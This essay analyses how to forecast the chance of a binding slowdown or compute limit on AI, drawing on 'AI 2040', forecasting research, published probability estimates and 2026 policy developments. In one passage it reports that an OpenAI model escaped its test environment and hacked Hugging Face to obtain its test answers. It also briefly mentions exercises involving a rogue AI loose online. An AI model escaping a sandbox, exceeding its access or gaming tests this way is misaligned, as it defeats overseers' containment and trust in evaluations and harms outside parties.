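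Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that every path in *AI 2040* leads to superintelligence by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. He is unsure whether AI will develop that way or turn out to be a more ordinary technology, and thinks Plan A makes sense only in the first case. thezvi agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

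Buterin suggests agreeing now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and considering a slowdown only if enough of them occur. People who expect slow progress could accept this because they think the triggers will never be met, and people who expect fast progress could accept it because they think the triggers will be met. thezvi objects that governments and companies have ignored warning signs before, and that nobody could make them keep such a promise. The triggers might also come too late, because AI could automate research inside a few companies before it caused mass unemployment.

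A scenario in which AI progress slows on its own after the deal would help with this dispute. The capability ceiling would never take effect, but companies would still have to publish their research and admit inspectors, and no large dividend would compensate anyone. The scenario would show what burdens the policy would impose if its designers are wrong about AI, and which restrictions governments could drop first.

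## How likely a policy break is

Readers of *AI 2040* will want to know how likely such a deal is. Planners who write scenarios as stories often refuse to estimate such probabilities, while trend impact analysis requires them. Both positions have good arguments.

### The case against giving a probability

A probability is useful only if the forecaster is reasonably well calibrated. For instance, it should rain on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that probabilities can be well calibrated even for very rare events. Anyone could calculate from the rules of the UK lottery that each set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816 of being drawn. Forecasters have no such rules for a treaty on AI compute, and almost no past cases to count.

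Goodwin and Wright list six causes of poor calibration, and several of them affect forecasts of a compute limit. There may be few similar past events, or they may have happened under conditions that no longer hold. Arms control treaties are an imperfect comparison because they covered weapons that governments owned, whereas private companies own most AI chips. People also judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example, so they may give a higher estimate in the week after an AI accident than a year later. And they tend to ignore the general record when they know one case well, as supporters of a treaty could easily do. In a study that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survive.

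Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, takes a deeper objection from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle called a decision "crucial" if it changes the circumstances in which people make it, so that nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. A deal between the United States and China to slow AI would be a crucial decision, so it makes little sense to ask how often such a deal happens.

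Shackle proposed rating outcomes by how much they would surprise a person, from no surprise to complete astonishment. Unlike probabilities, these ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance to an AI race, 30% to domestic rules and 20% to a treaty. A colleague then points out that the government might take over the AI companies, as a reader of *AI 2040* suggested. If the planner gives this new possibility 20%, the others have to shrink to 40%, 24% and 16%, although nothing about them has changed. Surprise ratings can stay as they were, which suits planners who expect to think of more possibilities later.

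### The case for giving one

People act on some probability of a policy break even when a forecast leaves it out. Suppose preparing for a compute limit costs a company $5 million and would save it $50 million if the limit came. If the company cares only about the average result and decides not to prepare, it is acting as if the chance of a limit were below 10%. Surprise ratings can't settle this decision, because a planner might find both the limit and its absence entirely unsurprising.

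A planner who calls a treaty "plausible" also can't be wrong, because the word fits whether or not a treaty follows. Giving a number, such as 15%, at least lets the planner build up a record of forecasts that can be compared with outcomes.

That record builds slowly, though. Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten unrelated questions about unlikely policies, one giving 3% each time and the other 15%. If none of the policies happens, that result had a 74% probability on the first forecaster's numbers and 20% on the second's, which favours the first by less than four to one. A forecaster can learn faster by also answering smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a bill will leave its committee by March.

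Scenario planning is also open to bias. Goodwin and Wright warn that its users may anchor their scenarios in current economic conditions and media concerns. They find every method problematic for rare events, and advise organisations to protect themselves against bad surprises or to make people challenge their own thinking, for example by appointing a devil's advocate. Leaving out the probability therefore hides the bias without removing it. A rough range with reasons seems better than a precise figure or no estimate, provided that nobody treats the ends of the range as firm limits.

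### How forecasters arrive at a number

Expert panels usually exchange reasons as well as estimates, as in the Delphi studies described earlier. Goodwin and Wright think this exchange can help when there are few past cases, but the panellists may all believe the same false theory. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, respond quickly to news but can follow whatever view is popular at the time. A forecasting platform collects many people's probabilities for the same question, publishes a combined figure, and scores the forecasters once the answer is known.

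Some exercises mix these approaches. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus brought its professional forecasters together with subject experts for a two-day workshop on policies to reduce AI risk, using both scenarios and forecasts. Combining the two groups is sensible because people who know a policy in detail may have little practice with probabilities, and forecasters may not know what the policy would require.

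A forecasting question about policy should be precise enough that people can later agree on the answer. A law that only makes companies file reports could count as a "yes" to "Will the United States regulate AI?" For a forecast of compute, the question should specify which quantity the rule limits, by what date, and whether the rule must be in force or only signed. The AI Diffusion Rule was published but never enforced, so the answer would have depended on which of these the question required.

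A forecasting platform can use conditional questions to ask what will happen if the policy takes effect. For example, it might ask how long AI's time horizon will be at the end of 2029 if Congress caps training compute before 2029, and ask separately about the case with no cap. It then cancels the question whose condition turns out to be false. The difference between the two answers generally doesn't measure the cap's effect.

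### Why capability may be higher where governments act

Governments are more likely to limit AI if its progress alarms them. AI is therefore more likely to have been advancing fast in futures with a limit than in futures without one.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a limit, the time horizon reaches 100 hours if progress is fast and 20 hours if it is slow. A limit cuts either figure by 40%. Governments adopt the limit in 60% of the fast futures but only 10% of the slow ones. Out of 100 possible futures:

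| Progress | Limit adopted? | Number of futures | Time horizon | Time horizon if the government had decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 30 | 60 hours | 100 hours |
| Fast | No | 20 | 100 hours | 60 hours |
| Slow | Yes | 5 | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| Slow | No | 45 | 20 hours | 12 hours |

In the 35 futures that adopted a limit, it cut AI capability by 40% in every case, lowering the average time horizon from 89 hours to 53. The 65 futures without a limit averaged 45 hours, so comparing the two groups' averages would wrongly suggest that the limit made AI more capable.

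Both conditional forecasts in this example are correct. A chip company that wants to know what the world will look like if a limit passes should use the 53-hour figure. A legislator deciding whether to vote for the limit needs to compare 53 with 89.

A forecaster can get the legislator's answer by holding earlier progress fixed, for example by asking about 2029 given both a cap and a particular time horizon just before Congress voted. In the table, this means comparing 60 hours with 100, or 12 with 20, and both comparisons give the right effect. Another approach is to ask about a cap that passes or fails by a single vote, since the two worlds should be very similar before the vote. Neither method is perfect, because an accident that the question doesn't mention could still change both the vote and what developers do next.

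In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, players in charge of governments often let events run until a specific incident made them reverse course, usually too late, according to Kokotajlo in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says the project has run about 100 exercises, and that in about four of them countries agreed to shut down AI development and rebuild it slowly because a rogue AI was loose on the internet. Most of the exercises started only months before AI automated AI research, so this rate is not an estimate of how often real governments would do the same.

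Some proposals would tie limits on AI to how capable it has become. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government decide in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to be dangerous. If research passed that threshold, the government would give companies reasons to move resources away from the riskiest work. Under such a rule, a limit would be direct evidence that AI had become more capable.

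### Published estimates

Few forecasts are directly about a limit on compute. The closest ones concern voluntary pauses or the plans in *AI 2040*. The date and exact terms of each forecast matter as much as its probability.

| Event | Who estimated it, and when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026 | 85 Metaculus forecasters, on a question opened in March 2024 | 2.5% (range 1–5%) |
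| Plan A, the verified deal with China | Five of the people who wrote *AI 2040*, 2026 | 3–15% |
| "Plan A (or something like it)" | The *AI 2040* team, as reported in July 2026 | 5–20% |
| Domestic regulation slows American AI by at least two months, without sabotage of China | The same five people, 2026 | 8–25% |
| Plan D, a race at nearly full speed | The same five people, 2026 | 25–50% |

The 2.5% estimate for a pause comes from Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), which covers a decision by a company, not a law. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. This makes the estimate a poor guide to the chance of another pause, though it doesn't show that the estimate was too low, because the pause came almost nine months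 after the question's deadline.

Hamamoto took the five-person ranges from a supplement to *AI 2040*. Larsen gave Plan D a 50% chance, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%, and each considered it the most likely plan. They recommend Plan A, so wishful thinking might have raised their estimates of that plan. Still, they work together and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among five strangers.

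A forecaster of compute or capability needs the chance of any binding slowdown, which is higher than the chance of Plan A alone. The lowest answers for Plan A and domestic regulation add up to 11%, and the highest add up to 40%. Each total may combine different people's answers, so it may not match any one person's estimate. Both totals also leave out Plan S, the shutdown, which the supplement counts under "Other".

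#### Why Kokotajlo changed the estimate

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. On 3 August, the host of the Lawfare interview said that Kokotajlo had since raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost, and the rest went to other outcomes. The incident therefore mainly persuaded Kokotajlo that an unrestrained race was less likely, and gave him much less reason to expect any particular restraint instead.

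Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a letter from AI company employees and by OpenAI and Anthropic's broad endorsement of it. An estimate that moves this much within a month could move back if the next few months are quiet.

### The political signals of 2026

Hamamoto describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in late July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Letters alone are weak evidence that a policy break is likely. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, and no leading company paused. The 2026 letter deserves more weight because its signatories work for the companies the effort would restrain.

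But it asks for less than a pause. thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that it seeks the ability to slow development later. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August, telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development and quoting their companies' earlier promises to do so if AI became too dangerous. A forecaster who counts all of these as support for "a slowdown" will overestimate the support for any one version.

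In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed giving government the power to block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Such a wait would be a much smaller break than the two-year stops in the earlier examples.

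Bills in Congress became stronger over the same period. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 mainly as a disclosure bill. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a revised version of the act and two other major proposals would each let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act, which would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

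Most of that draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A law can therefore be much more likely to pass than to change the trend in time.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. The proposal raises the odds of some international agreement more than the odds of one that limits compute, because governments could sign the compact without slowing AI training.

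Opponents also have influence. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare for pacing but aren't certain its benefits outweigh its downsides, partly because officials might carry it out badly. They also worry that a political backlash could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would also be a policy break, and a forecaster who follows only the safety bills would miss it.

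thezvi traces most sincere disagreement about AI policy to different expectations of how fast AI will improve. If that is right, some opposition should fade if progress is alarming and harden if it is not, which is the pattern in the table of 100 futures. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are poor at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things. That is a reason for wide ranges in both directions, since support can also disappear.

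A policy break may also be possible without a new law. thezvi quotes Samuel Hammond's suggestion of an industry agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which companies could coordinate delays with narrow exemptions from competition law. A question about whether Congress will pass a binding AI law would resolve "no" even if such an agreement slowed every leading American company.

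### Using the probability without losing the break

Averaging compute or capability across futures with and without a limit can describe a world that nobody expects. Averaging the chances of a stated event is safe, because the result is still a chance. If p is the probability of a limit, then

P(milestone by 2030) = p · P(milestone by 2030, given a limit) + (1 − p) · P(milestone by 2030, given no limit)

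Suppose the milestone has an 80% chance without a limit and a 40% chance with one. If p, the probability of a limit, is 11%, the overall chance is about 76%, and if p is 40%, it is 64%. The large disagreement about policy therefore changes the overall chance by only about 12 percentage points. The two conditional chances should be ordinary forecasts for each kind of future, and they should account for the tendency of governments to act when progress is fast.

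A forecaster can publish this overall chance next to the compute paths with and without the limit, and the probability of each path. Readers can then replace p with their own estimate and keep the rest. If the limit might take several forms, each form needs its own path and probability, because a 90-day wait and a ten-year treaty would affect compute differently.

The separate paths matter most when someone has to choose between options, such as a company deciding whether to build a data centre only for training large models or a more flexible one that can also serve ordinary customers.

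| Design | Profit without a limit | Profit with a limit | Average profit if p is 11% | Average profit if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $100 million | −$60 million | $82 million | $36 million |
| Flexible | $80 million | $30 million | $75 million | $60 million |

The designs are equally good on average when p is about 18%, so the company only needs to judge whether p is above or below that. The range from 11% to 40% includes values on both sides. Wrongly choosing the flexible design costs about $8 million on average if p is 11%, while wrongly choosing the training-only design costs $24 million if p is 40%. A company that cannot narrow the range therefore has a good reason to build the flexible design, the kind of protection Goodwin and Wright recommend when nobody can calibrate the odds.
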